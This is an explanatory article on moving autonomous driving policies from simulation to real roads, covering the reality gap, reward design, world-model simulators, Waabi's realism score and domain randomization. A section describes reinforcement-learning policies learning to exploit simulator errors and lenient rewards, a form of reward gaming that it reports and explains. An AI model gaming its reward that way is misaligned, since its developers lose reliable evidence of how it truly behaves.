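# Moving driving policies from simulation to real roads with human guidance

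## Why a driving policy that works in simulation can fail on the road

An autonomous vehicle drives itself for all or part of a trip. Its software turns readings from cameras and other sensors into steering and speed commands. Developers increasingly let a computer learn this step from data or practice instead of writing the rules by hand, and the learned function is called a *policy*. Much of a policy's practice and testing takes place in a simulator, a program that computes a virtual road, its traffic, the vehicle's sensor readings and the vehicle's motion.

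A driving policy can do well in simulation and fail on the road if it was trained with information that a real car doesn't have. For example, a simulator can give the policy a perfect overhead map that shows every lane, car and pedestrian in the right place, even a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. A real car with a single forward camera has to estimate that map from a flat image, so the far end of the road is blurred, nothing behind the car appears, and a cyclist may be shown a metre from her true position. When *Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the perfect map with a one-camera estimate, the share of test routes that its policy finished without a collision or an intervention fell from 57% to 20%. This test used the CARLA simulator as a stand-in for a real road, and a real vehicle would have added differences in steering, braking and traffic. Such differences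 are a problem for *zero-shot transfer*, which means putting a simulation-trained policy on a real vehicle with no further training on real data.

### How a policy learns, and why in a simulator

There are two main ways to train a policy. In imitation learning, developers record people driving and adjust the policy until its commands match theirs. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one; an algorithm then adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) points out that a policy trained by reinforcement learning improves by making mistakes, and some mistakes are unacceptable in the real world. A policy that must have collisions to learn to avoid them cannot start training on public streets.

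In a simulator, a driving policy can crash without hurting anyone, and the crash takes only a fraction of a second of computing. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes modern simulators that run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time. An engineer can also restore the exact moment before a child steps out from behind a bus and run it again with a wetter road or a different policy, which no test track allows. Testing benefits from these advantages too. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) adds that each change to the software can require fresh evidence, and that road tests expose other people to the failures the tests aim to find.

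### The reality gap and the performance gap

All of this depends on how much a simulated result tells anyone about the road, and here two quantities need separate names. The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulated and the real environment in sensing, vehicle motion and the behaviour of others. The *performance gap* is the difference between how well one policy does in simulation and how well it does in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues write the reality gap as having two main parts, one for dynamics and one for perception:

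$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{M}_r}\left[D\left(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\right)\right]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{S}_r}\left[D\left(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\right)\right]$$

Here *s* is the state of the world (where everything is and how fast it moves) and *a* is the vehicle's command. *T* gives the probability of each possible next state, *O* gives the probability of each possible sensor reading, and *D* is some measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. 𝔼 is an average over states and commands from the real environment. The first formula is therefore the average difference between what happens next in the real world and in the simulator when both cars start in the same situation and receive the same command. This includes what other road users do, since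 a pedestrian's next step is part of the next state.

The performance gap concerns one policy, π:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|, \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

*J* is the policy's expected total reward over a trip of *T* steps, where *R* is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In practice, researchers often use a success rate or lap time instead of *J*.

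Da and colleagues keep the sign of the performance gap instead of taking its absolute value, and the sign distinguishes two different problems. If a policy does better in simulation than on the road, developers gain false confidence in it. If it does worse in simulation, they get false alarms and spend time fixing defects that the real vehicle does not have. A small gap does not by itself show that a policy drives well, since a policy that never moves the car would have a gap of zero.

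By definition, a performance gap compares the same policy in simulation and in reality. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that one policy averaged 9.8 metres a second on a simulated trail, while real runs outdoors reached 3.0 to 3.8. The difference between these speeds doesn't measure the performance gap, because the outdoor runs used a different policy with different training. On an indoor circuit, a single policy took 6.1 seconds a lap in simulation and 6.85 seconds on the real bicycle, an average speed 11% lower.

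A large reality gap can occur with a small performance gap. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) built a small indoor car and a simulated copy of it, and drove both around the same track with the same obstacles. The copy was inaccurate in places. Given identical commands, it turned left in a circle whose radius was 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres. They tested two control systems, a neural network that maps camera images directly to commands and a modular system that locates obstacles by LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with light) and then plans a path around them. When the obstacles were in plain view on straight stretches, both systems succeeded in all five real runs and all five simulated runs, because the task left enough room for error that the copy's inaccuracy did not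 matter.

The reverse can also happen, though the example here is invented. Suppose a simulator is right about everything except the brakes, which respond a tenth of a second sooner than the real ones. A policy trained in it by reinforcement learning to make trips quickly brakes late and always stops one metre behind the car in front. On the road, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 1.4 metres during that extra tenth of a second, so the same policy hits the car in front every time. Averaging can hide such a fault even further. A simulator that is wrong only on ice will have a small reality gap when averaged over a year of driving, and that average can't be used to predict how the policy will drive on an icy morning.

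### Where the gap comes from

Surveys divide the reality gap in different ways. Da and colleagues divide it into observation, action, transition and reward. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, divides it into dynamics, observation, distribution (whether training covered the situations that arise) and objective (whether success in simulation is also success in the real world). For driving, it helps to consider five sources of the gap in turn, treating other road users separately from the physics of the car.

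Sensing is the most familiar cause. Simulated cameras often leave out lens flare and the skew that a rolling shutter gives to fast-moving objects, and simulated LiDAR doesn't reproduce well how reflections vary with material and angle. Aljalbout and colleagues note that many simulators add simple random noise of a fixed size, whereas real errors depend on the scene and persist over time. For example, low sun on a wet road can hide the same pedestrian from a camera in every frame for a full second. Tests with the indoor car show how clean simulated readings can hide failures. With one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, the modular system failed in four of eight real runs and in none of eight simulated ones. When the researchers bypassed the sensing and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions, all eight real runs succeeded. Simulation can also wrongly predict failure. On the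 same layout, the camera network, which was trained on real images, failed all five simulated runs but passed all five real ones.

A policy can also fail because a real vehicle responds to commands differently from the simulated one. The same steering command moves two vehicles differently if they differ in wheelbase or in steering ratio (how far the road wheels turn for a given turn of the steering wheel), and grip and braking distance change with rain, tyre wear and load. Real steering motors and brakes also take time to respond, while most simulators carry out a command at once. A policy trained without this delay steers left, receives an image in which the car has not yet turned, and steers further left. The car overshoots, the correction overshoots the other way, and the car weaves down its lane. Developers cannot always model the delay well because vendors often restrict access to the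 low-level controllers and their filters, as Aljalbout and colleagues observe.

Other road users are harder to model than the car, because people react to context and sometimes act irrationally. Simulators usually represent them as simple agents with preset motions and a few basic reactions. Huang and colleagues gave their simulated pedestrians random walking speeds between 0.8 and 1.5 metres a second, but none of them runs for a bus or turns back halfway across the road to pick up a dropped phone. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped in their 2026 review, 50 addressed the realism of simulated traffic and 56 addressed camera perception, but only 12 addressed pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

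A policy can also fail in situations that its training never covered. Developers restrict a system to an *operational design domain*, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which they intend it to drive, but even inside those limits training only samples what can happen. The training may have included many traffic cones but no mattress lying in the road. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark in CARLA, isolates this problem by pairing each altered route with a familiar one at the same place and with the same traffic, so that any drop in performance comes from the alteration. Both routes are simulated, so the benchmark can expose poor coverage without any mismatch between simulated and real sensors or tyres. *Fail2Drive* does not claim that its results carry over directly to real roads. The indoor car faced both problems, gaps in training and an inaccurate simulation. The camera network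 had learned from 50 laps in one room. In a second room, with a different floor and background, it failed all three real runs but passed all three simulated ones, probably because the simulator's static visuals masked the change, though three runs of each kind is a small sample.

The last source of failure is the reward. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021) describes the usual driving reward as a weighted sum, with collisions the most common term for safety and speed the most common for efficiency. The weights determine how often a policy can crash and still score higher than a parked car. Suppose a policy earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 10 per collision. If it crashes every 20 kilometres, it nets 10 points over that distance, while a parked car gets nothing, so the reward favours driving for any policy that crashes less than once in 10 kilometres.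 *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports this break-even point for nine published reward functions. Even the strictest of them would favour driving for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17.

There is a case for lenient rewards, at least early in training. If the penalty for collisions is too large, an unskilled policy scores best by staying still, and then it learns nothing about driving. According to the paper, a better starting policy can avoid this problem, and the weight on collisions should generally rise as the policy improves. Even a well-weighted reward can favour unsafe driving. If a simulator counts every trip without contact as a success, passing a cyclist at 20 centimetres scores the same as passing at a metre and a half. If researchers scored the real trips by the same rule, the performance gap would not reveal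 this fault.

### How a policy comes to exploit a simulator's errors

Reinforcement learning makes simulator errors more harmful because it can train a policy to exploit them. The algorithm cannot distinguish reward earned by good driving from reward earned through a mistake in the program. Suppose the simulated tyres grip too well in fast, tight bends. If the policy happens to take a bend faster than usual during training, it stays on the road, arrives earlier and earns more reward. The algorithm then makes fast cornering a little more likely, and after enough repetitions the policy has a settled habit that would send a real car off the road. The same thing can happen with simulated people. If the program's drivers always brake when another car pushes in, the policy can learn that pushing in is the best way to merge.

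Some simulator errors that a policy can exploit are purely numerical. A simulator advances time in small steps, and objects may sink slightly into each other, get pushed when they should not, or stick where they should slide. *Physical AI* recommends replaying a sample of successful runs with smaller time steps or slightly altered contact settings, which is easy to do, and discarding any behaviour that no longer succeeds. That should catch a policy that relies on numerical errors, but not one that relies on other drivers always yielding, because the simulated drivers would still yield with smaller time steps.

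A small reality gap is also less reassuring when a policy exploits the simulator's errors. The formula averages the simulator's error over situations from the real environment, but a policy that has learned to exploit an error steers toward the situations where the simulator is most wrong. A simulator that engineers have validated on ordinary human driving may therefore be much less accurate for the policy trained in it.

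### Why small errors grow

In a *closed-loop test*, a driving policy's actions change what it senses next. This doesn't happen when a fixed recording is replayed, or in most computer-vision tests, where a mistake on one picture has no effect on the next. For example, if a policy has imitated careful drivers who stay in the middle of the lane, a small steering error might move the car 20 centimetres to the right. The camera now shows the road from a position that is rare in the recordings, so the next command is slightly worse and the car moves further right, where the recordings have even fewer examples. In the worst case, the expected total error from pure imitation can grow with the square of the number of steps.

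The feedback that can make drift grow also lets a competent driver notice it and steer back. A policy can learn to do the same if its training includes recoveries, and the recordings for the indoor car included some laps in which the car returned from off the track. But replaying a recording cannot test whether a policy has this skill, because the recorded car stays in its lane whatever the policy commands. *Shadow mode*, which means running a policy on live sensor data without letting it control the vehicle, has the same limit. It shows where the policy disagrees with the human driver, but not what would have happened if the policy had been driving.

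Length alone is hard on a policy, even without any snowballing. Take one that issues 10 commands a second, with a 0.1% chance of a serious error at each, and assume that the errors are independent. One minute contains 600 steps, so the chance of getting through it without a serious error is

$$0.999^{600} \approx 0.55$$

or about 55%. A policy that is right 99.9% of the time fails in nearly every second minute. Over ten minutes its chance drops to about 0.25%. To have a 99% chance of a clean hour, it would need an error rate of roughly one in 3.6 million steps. This is why accuracy figures that sound excellent for a single image say so little about a trip.

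Treating errors as independent is a simplification. In practice they cluster, since glare that spoils one frame will also spoil the next. If the same 0.1% of bad steps always came in bursts of ten, about 94% of minutes would have no errors, many more than if errors were independent, but each burst would last a full second, with no good frame in between from which the policy could recover. In closed loop, one error also raises the chance of another. The error rate varies along the route too, so an average over an empty road and a busy junction would not accurately describe the risk on either.

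### Human guidance and five views on closing the gap

People can supply what the simulator lacks through *human guidance*, which means the demonstrations, takeovers, ratings or preferences that a person gives a policy to learn from. A demonstration is a recording of someone driving. A rating scores a stretch of the policy's own driving, and a preference picks the better of two stretches, which is often easier than scoring either one. In a *takeover*, a person overrides the policy and controls the vehicle. On a real road that person is usually the *safety driver*, a trained person in the vehicle who watches the policy drive and takes over when needed. Takeovers happen in situations that the policy itself has got into, including ones that a good human driver would never have reached. *Physical AI* warns that if engineers save only the smooth driving after a takeover, a model may credit the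 policy with what the human did, and if they save only the moments before it, the model cannot learn how to recover.

Developers and researchers disagree about where to put their effort. Some try to make the simulator match the road by calibrating it against real measurements or replacing parts of it with a *world model*, a learned model that generates what the sensors would show next, given the vehicle's actions. Others expect the simulator to stay wrong and want a policy that works anyway. One method is *domain randomization*, which varies the simulator's appearance and physics during training so that the policy does not depend on one setting. A third group wants people to guide the policy during simulated training, where they can correct bad habits before the policy reaches a vehicle and where a late reaction injures nobody. A fourth group prefers to correct the policy on the real vehicle,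 arguing that a person in a simulator can only correct the mistakes the simulator can produce. A fifth group relies on long supervised driving on public roads, until the developer can present a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Few developers need to choose only one of these approaches. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend reducing the reality gap as far as possible, training the policy to cope with the remainder, and then adjusting the simulator after real-world trials.

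## The case for making the simulator match the road

Serious crashes are too rare for a developer to learn about them by driving. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, estimates that human drivers have a life-threatening accident about once in 10 million miles (16 million kilometres) and a fatal one about once in 100 million. A truck with a human driver covers at most 100,000 miles a year, so a fleet of 1,000 trucks would need a year to average one fatal crash. Raquel Urtasun founded and runs Waabi, a Canadian self-driving truck company. Its trucks drive hundreds of miles on straight highways, where few dangerous situations arise by chance, according to TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*.

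Developers can't stage most of these events either. Nobody can ethically send a child into the path of an 80,000-pound (36-tonne) truck to find out whether it stops. On this view, the simulator has to supply the dangerous events for both training and testing, and it has to be accurate enough for the results to apply to real roads. Urtasun told Tech Brew that solving every case in a simulator doesn't matter "if it's not correlated with reality."

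How accurate a simulator must be depends on its use. Urtasun describes three levels: a basic simulator catches bugs in new software, a better one predicts where the system will fail, and the best can supply evidence for a safety case. Regulators have also begun to ask how credible a simulation is when it is used as safety evidence. Urtasun calls a simulator realistic if the driving system behaves in it as it would on the road in the same situation. By this definition, a crude-looking simulator could be more realistic than a photorealistic one with the wrong braking delay.

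The simulator also needs to match the road when it is used for training. Waabi (2022) describes a policy learning to merge in its simulator, Waabi World. At first the policy hits another vehicle, later it brakes and lets the vehicle pass, and after more practice it speeds up slightly so that neither has to brake. Speeding up is the best of these manoeuvres only if real drivers respond to it as the simulated driver did.

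### How developers build a simulator

The traditional method, used in CARLA, is to build the simulated world by hand. Artists model each tree, building and car and give it a texture and a material, and a physics engine computes how things move and collide. Engineers have full control of such a world and can put a pedestrian wherever they like, but each new object takes labour, and Waabi argues that the result lacks the variety of real streets. Simulating the sensors is harder still, because a program that traces light through the scene has to reproduce mirror-like reflections in camera images, false LiDAR returns from exhaust and fog, and radar echoes that arrive by several routes.

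A hand-made engine can still copy a real place. *DriveE2E* (2025) rebuilds real intersections inside CARLA and fills them with traffic that follows movements recorded by roadside sensors. Engineers call such a copy of a particular place, vehicle or event a *digital twin*.

A twin also has to move like the original, and for this engineers fit the simulator's physical parameters to measurements, a step called *system identification*. They drive the real vehicle through a set of manoeuvres, record its position and speed, and give the simulated vehicle the same commands. An algorithm then searches for the parameters that bring the two recordings closest together:

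$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\| x_t^{\text{real}} - x_t^{\text{sim}}(\theta) \right\|^2$$

Here θ is the list of unknown parameters, such as tyre grip and steering delay, and *x* is the vehicle's measured or simulated state at time *t*. The small indoor car from the previous section turned left in a circle of radius 1.79 metres, while its simulated copy made one of 0.98 metres. In the simplest model of steering, without tyre slip, the radius equals the wheelbase divided by the tangent of the wheel angle. If the copy's wheelbase is right, the tangent of its wheel angle is about 1.8 times too large, and an engineer can reduce that angle until the circles match.

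A simulator can match road tests well and still have the wrong parameters. Suppose a real truck weighs 20 tonnes and its brakes supply 100 kilonewtons of force, so it slows at 5 metres per second squared. A simulated truck of 24 tonnes with 120 kilonewtons of braking slows at the same rate, so a braking test wouldn't reveal the error. But with 10 tonnes of cargo on each, the real truck needs about 94 metres to stop from 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour), and the simulated one about 89. Weighing the truck would fix this error, but other pairs of parameters are harder to separate, and how far a fit can be trusted depends on the range of manoeuvres used to make it.

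### Scenes reconstructed from recordings

Instead of drawing a street, developers can now compute one from a driving log. A vehicle records the street with cameras and often LiDAR, and an algorithm builds a three-dimensional scene that reproduces those recordings. In a *neural radiance field* (NeRF), a neural network gives the colour and opacity of every point in space. *3D Gaussian splatting* uses a large number of soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs instead. Both produce the colour *C* of a pixel by adding up what lies along its line of sight, from front to back:

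$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i} (1-\alpha_j)$$

The colour of the *i*-th point or blob is *c*, and its opacity α runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (solid). The product is the share of light that gets past everything in front. If the first blob has an opacity of 0.9, it contributes 90% of its colour to the pixel and leaves at most 10% for whatever is behind it. The algorithm compares the computed pixels with the recorded ones and adjusts the scene until they match. Engineers can then move the virtual camera and compute a new image.

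However, the recordings only constrain the reconstruction along the cameras' original lines of sight. Suppose the recording vehicle drove straight past a parked van. No camera recorded the space behind the van, so the algorithm could put anything there without making the match worse. If a policy then swerves two metres to the left in the simulator, that space comes into the virtual camera's view. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a technical report from the chipmaker, lists the typical results as blur, ghost images, missing regions and shapes that float in the air. Moving people are also difficult to reconstruct, because their limbs change position between frames.

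These faults are worst where a closed-loop test is most useful. The images are good while the policy drives as the recorded driver did, but the log already records what happens in that case. The test is meant for cases where the policy brakes late or swerves, and the images get worse when it leaves the recorded path.

### Scenes generated by a world model

A generative world model learns from a large collection of video to produce views that no camera recorded. In February 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, announced the Waymo World Model. Waymo built it by further training Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive 3D environments, to produce LiDAR readings as well as camera images.

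Engineers control the Waymo model with driving commands, a layout of the road and its users, or a written description. They can also give it ordinary dashcam video, and it generates the scene as Waymo's sensors would have recorded it. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. Waymo reports that the model stays realistic on routes where Gaussian splatting breaks down, but it published no accuracy figures, so outsiders can judge this only from the videos.

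NVIDIA has published much more about its own model, OmniDreams, which it trained on about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries. The model takes as input one starting camera frame, a text description of weather and light, and a moving diagram with lines for lanes and boxes for vehicles and people. It also stores recent frames so that, for example, a red car stays red. It outputs video from one or four camera views, but no LiDAR data.

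In a test, the policy chooses a path. A separate program, AlpaSim, then moves the vehicle and the traffic and updates the diagram, which OmniDreams turns into the next frames. Because AlpaSim sets the positions of the cars, better images from OmniDreams would not correct unrealistic traffic, such as drivers who always give way.

The four-camera version generates 16 frames at a time, about half a second of video, and the policy can't change course during that half-second. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 7.4 metres in that time. In NVIDIA's main comparison, the policies therefore made a new plan every 533 milliseconds, although the usual protocol for one of them allows a new plan every 100 milliseconds.

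NVIDIA measured the realism of OmniDreams' video by its *Fréchet video distance*, which is lower when the statistics of generated and real video are more alike. Over 20-second runs, the distance rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five, so the video became less realistic as the run went on. With an earlier training method, the distance ended at 409.2. NVIDIA also compared OmniDreams with NuRec, its own reconstruction simulator based on Gaussian splatting. The two scored about the same close to the recorded path, but further away NuRec's video got much worse while OmniDreams' video stayed fairly stable.

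In the other test, NVIDIA ran four driving policies through 501 scenes in both simulators and counted collisions and departures from the road. The policies ranked in the same order in both, which *NVIDIA OmniDreams* presents as direct evidence that the model is a faithful proxy for the real world.

I would be more cautious about that claim, a reader might fairly think, since no real vehicle took part.

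NVIDIA's test used NuRec as a stand-in for reality and counted an incident only while the car was within four metres of the recorded path, where NuRec is most reliable. Three of the four policies were the same model with four, two and one cameras, so most of the ranking shows only that driving gets worse with fewer cameras. The test is evidence that two simulators agree near recorded paths. Generative models have their main advantage further away, but there NVIDIA's evidence is about how the video looks, not how a policy drives in it.

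### Paired testing and Waabi's realism score

Urtasun argues against relying on statistics of this kind. Suppose a truck brakes hard equally often in simulation and on the road. In simulation it brakes because the software falsely detects pedestrians in crowds, and on the road because it misreads shreds of tyre on the highway. An engineer who trusted the simulator would fix the wrong fault.

Her alternative is paired testing, which compares individual drives. Waabi's trucks record their sensor readings and the state of the driving software as they travel. Engineers pick a moment from the recording, rebuild the scene as a digital twin, and start a closed-loop simulation from there with the same software release. After about 20 seconds, they compare the virtual truck's path with the real truck's. They stop there because, according to TTNews, no simulator can reproduce complex interactions for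 long.

The comparison covers the whole chain at once. A mistake in the sensor readings, the computer's delays, the gear shifts or the behaviour of another driver can push the two paths apart. Waabi combines the results into one number:

$$\text{realism score} = (1 - \text{average relative distance}) \times 100$$

In March 2025 Waabi announced a score of 99.7% for its simulator. To explain the score, Urtasun told TTNews that when a truck travelling at 30 metres a second advances 30 metres, Waabi can predict where everything will be to within 10 centimetres, an error of about 0.3%. Waabi ran the tests itself. TTNews puts the sample at "many thousands" of snippets, including lane changes, hard braking and oncoming traffic, but Urtasun's post gives no exact count. The five scenes she shows, all ordinary lane changes or merges, scored between 99.0% and 99.8%.

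Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the driverless-car company Wayve, called the match "a strong result" but told TTNews that its significance was unclear without technical details. The details matter because the published formula doesn't separate errors along the road from errors sideways. A truck travelling at 30 metres a second covers 600 metres in 20 seconds, so if its error stayed at 0.3% of the distance travelled, it would end up 1.8 metres off. Along the road, that is a delay of 0.06 seconds and hardly matters, but sideways it would put the truck over the lane line, since an American highway lane leaves only about half a metre on each side.

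The score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. On an open highway, a crude simulator that got the truck's speed wrong by 1% and everything else right would still score about 99%. Two real drives from the same starting point would also differ a little, and no simulator can be expected to match a real drive more closely than a second real drive would. Waabi can't measure that difference on a public highway because the traffic never repeats exactly.

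### From routine driving to rare events

A high average can hide a few very bad results. For example, if 990 of 1,000 snippets had an error of 0.1% and the other ten had an error of 20%, the average error would be 0.3% and the score would be 99.7%. Over 600 metres, an error of 20% is 120 metres, which could mean that the real truck made an emergency stop and the virtual one drove on. Those ten snippets would matter more to a safety case than the other 990 combined. Publishing the worst scores, or separate scores for hard braking and for near misses, would show whether the average hides such errors.

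Paired testing also depends on real driving, which rarely includes the serious accidents that simulation was supposed to let developers study. Ten thousand randomly chosen snippets of 600 metres (0.37 miles) cover about 3,700 miles. At Urtasun's rate of one life-threatening accident in 10 million miles, the chance that the sample contains even one is about 1 in 2,700. Waabi can choose its snippets deliberately, but only from things that have happened to its trucks. Developers can also simulate rare events more often than they occur and weight the results back down, but the weighting doesn't correct errors in how the simulator plays out those events.

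A generated event has no real drive to compare it with. NVIDIA's researchers inserted unusual objects into the first frame of a scene, and after some extra training OmniDreams gave them plausible motion. Researchers can judge only whether the motion is plausible, because nobody has a recording of those objects on that road. Waymo's conversion of dashcam videos comes closer to allowing a real comparison, and the company says it gives the highest degree of realism because the scene comes from actual footage. But the footage shows what happened around somebody else's car, so it can be used to check the scenery but not how Waymo's car would have driven or how others would have responded to it.

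Developers have several answers. Urtasun says that simulation is "a very important part of the evidence" for removing the human from the cab, but not the only part, and that Waabi will also meet the industry's existing standards. She also wants evidence that the simulator matches the road across a very large number of situations, so a score from lane changes alone would not satisfy her own test. Waymo argues that a model trained only on a company's own driving learns from a limited range of situations, whereas Genie 3 learned from a huge and varied set of videos and can apply that knowledge to events the fleet has never encountered.

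There is also a more general reply, which seems to me the best of them.

A rare event consists largely of familiar parts. Waabi World simulates the truck's momentum, its gear shifts and the delays of its computer, which are the same whether the object ahead is a mattress or a car. If paired tests show that the simulator gets these parts right, there is some reason to trust it when they occur in a new combination. This argument is weaker for parts that behave differently in an emergency, such as tyres at the limit of their grip. Engineers can measure the tyres' behaviour on a closed track, but they can't measure in the same way how a frightened driver in the next lane will react to a swerving truck.

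A generated scene can be useful for finding faults even without a matching real scene. When a policy drives into a simulated elephant, engineers can check whether the failure could happen on a road. If it couldn't, they have lost some time. When a policy avoids the elephant, they learn much less, because the simulator may have made the animal too easy to detect. So a generative model can be useful as a source of difficult tests well before its results can count as proof of safety. Wayve uses simulation in roughly this way. Shotton says that the company mixes virtual and real testing and wants its simulations to be harder than past driving, while real roads supply the spontaneous interactions that simulation may miss.

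### Waabi's driverless launch

In March 2025, Waabi's trucks were driving in Texas with a human in the cab, and the company planned to act on its evidence by removing that person before the end of the year. By the autumn the target had changed. BetaKit's *Waabi’s self-driving system now powers Volvo’s new autonomous truck* quotes Urtasun as saying the company was "tracking toward driverless software readiness" by the end of 2025. An observer would stay in the cab until a truck with fully redundant hardware was ready. Such a truck has a second set of critical systems, such as brakes and steering, that takes over if the first fails. Slides that Waabi (2025) presented in November give the same two-part plan.

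A year later, the trucks still had an observer on board. In September, Nichols (2026) reported in *Waabi COO says company’s autonomous trucks are ready for deployment* that Waabi was waiting for Volvo, which builds the truck, to complete its technical validation. On 5 October, Volvo (2026) announced the first customer runs, between Dallas and Houston, "with an observer in the driver's seat". In December, Waabi began hauling cement from Dallas to a data-centre site in West Texas, and the Russian-language report *Автономные грузовики Waabi уже выполняют перевозки цемента из Далласа* (2026) notes that the company had not yet begun driverless operation and expected to do so in 2027.

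Waabi attributes the delay to the truck, not the simulator. Its chief operating officer, Lior Ron, told FreightWaves' *Beyond the highway* that the only safe way to remove the driver is to use a manufacturer-approved truck with redundant systems. Waabi has also run trucks with nobody on board on a closed track in Phoenix, according to its *From closed course to public roads*. The delay is therefore no evidence that the 99.7% was wrong, but it means there are no driverless trips on public roads yet to check the simulator's predictions against. The delay also shows a limit of the approach, since even a perfect simulation could only confirm that a truck with one braking system needs a second.

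### Tests against physical vehicles

Independent researchers have mostly studied the question with small cars, which they can crash cheaply and run through the same scene many times. In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco and colleagues compared tests on a small physical vehicle with tests on its digital twin. Even with a faithful twin, they found critical shortcomings that threaten any testing done in simulation alone. They also found that developers could skip the physical run for some kinds of test, either because the result was the same in simulation or because the driving network's uncertainty there helped predict the real result.

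In the 2025 study of the indoor car, Lambertenghi and colleagues also looked for the cause of the mismatch by adding two arrangements between full simulation and full reality. In one, the real car drove around the room, but its software received only simulated sensor readings. In the other, called mixed reality, the software received real camera and LiDAR readings with virtual obstacles inserted into them. Only mixed reality reproduced the failures of the real system, and differences in sensing changed the car's behavior more than differences in motion did.

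That result supports improving the simulated sensors before the physics, at least for a light car at low speed on an indoor floor. Simulating a loaded truck braking in the rain requires much more accurate physics, so the priority could well be different there.

A test with another miniature car suggests how much appearance alone can matter. *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) took a policy trained on real camera images and ran it in a digital twin of the same track. The policy strayed from its route by 28.0 centimetres on average. The researchers then trained a network on 2,559 matched pairs of simulated and real images to make the simulated ones look real. The error fell to 13.1 centimetres, so more than half of it had come from how the images looked. However, the method needs matched images from the real place, which a developer doesn't have for a street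 that no vehicle has recorded.

The clearest recent figures on how well simulated success rates correlate with real ones come from robot arms. *SimFoundry* (2026) defines the two usual measures. Pearson's *r* is close to 1 when real scores rise linearly with simulated ones. The *mean maximum rank violation* is 0 when the simulator ranks the policies in the same order as the real tests. *DREAM* (2026) ran the same policies on a real arm and in a simulated reconstruction of its workspace. On its two tasks, *r* was 0.98 and 0.99, with no rank violations.

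These are impressive numbers, but each task compared only three policies, and a simulator that ranked them at random would get the order right one time in six. The simulated success rates were also 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones in all but one case. *r* doesn't reflect this gap, because a constant offset leaves it unchanged. An error of that size matters little to an engineer who wants to know which of two policies is better, but it would make the simulator useless for showing that a truck has a serious accident less than once in 10 million miles.

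There is still little evidence on whether simulated tests of full-size vehicles give the right results, which matters most. In a 2026 review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 94% reported some kind of measurement or validation, but only 61 studies combined measures from more than one relevant area (sensing, vehicle motion, driving behaviour and safety outcomes). A study that measures only whether its images look more real can't show whether the test results are right. Lambertenghi and colleagues also warn that success with a scaled-down car doesn't show that the same method works for a full-size one. Developers could narrow this gap by publishing closed-track runs with matching simulations. For example, they could repeat an emergency stop with a dummy in the road and compare each run with its simulation.

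## The case for policies that tolerate an imperfect simulator

No simulator can match the road exactly, partly because a vehicle's load, tyres and grip keep changing. Some developers conclude that a policy has to handle a range of conditions anyway, and that if the range is wide enough, the policy will also handle the simulator's errors.

A simulator that leaves out realistic images and detailed physics is also cheaper and much faster to run, so a policy can practise far more in it. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple that computes traffic 360,000 times faster than real time, for less than $5 per million kilometres.

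### Domain randomization

Domain randomization changes the goal of training. Instead of maximizing the policy's reward in one simulator, the algorithm maximizes its average reward over many versions of it:

$$J_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[J_{\xi}(\pi)\right]$$

Here ξ is one complete collection of settings, such as low sun, worn tyres and a steering delay of a tenth of a second. The engineers choose *p*, the distribution from which the program draws a new ξ for each practice trip. *J* with the subscript ξ is the policy's expected total reward under those settings.

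The method became popular through work on robot arms. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects using only simulated pictures with random, deliberately unrealistic textures. They reasoned that with enough variety in training, the real world may resemble one more variation. The network located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres, accurately enough for a robot to pick them out of clutter.

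Over the next two years, researchers extended the idea from appearance to physics, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) summarizes this work. One group varied the simulated dynamics while training an arm to move objects to a given place. Another used real runs to correct the range of settings step by step. Later work made the simulated environments harder as training went on.

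Randomization still needs a reasonable simulator. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually calibrate the simulator first, using the kind of parameter fitting described in the previous section, so that the range of random settings includes the real ones.

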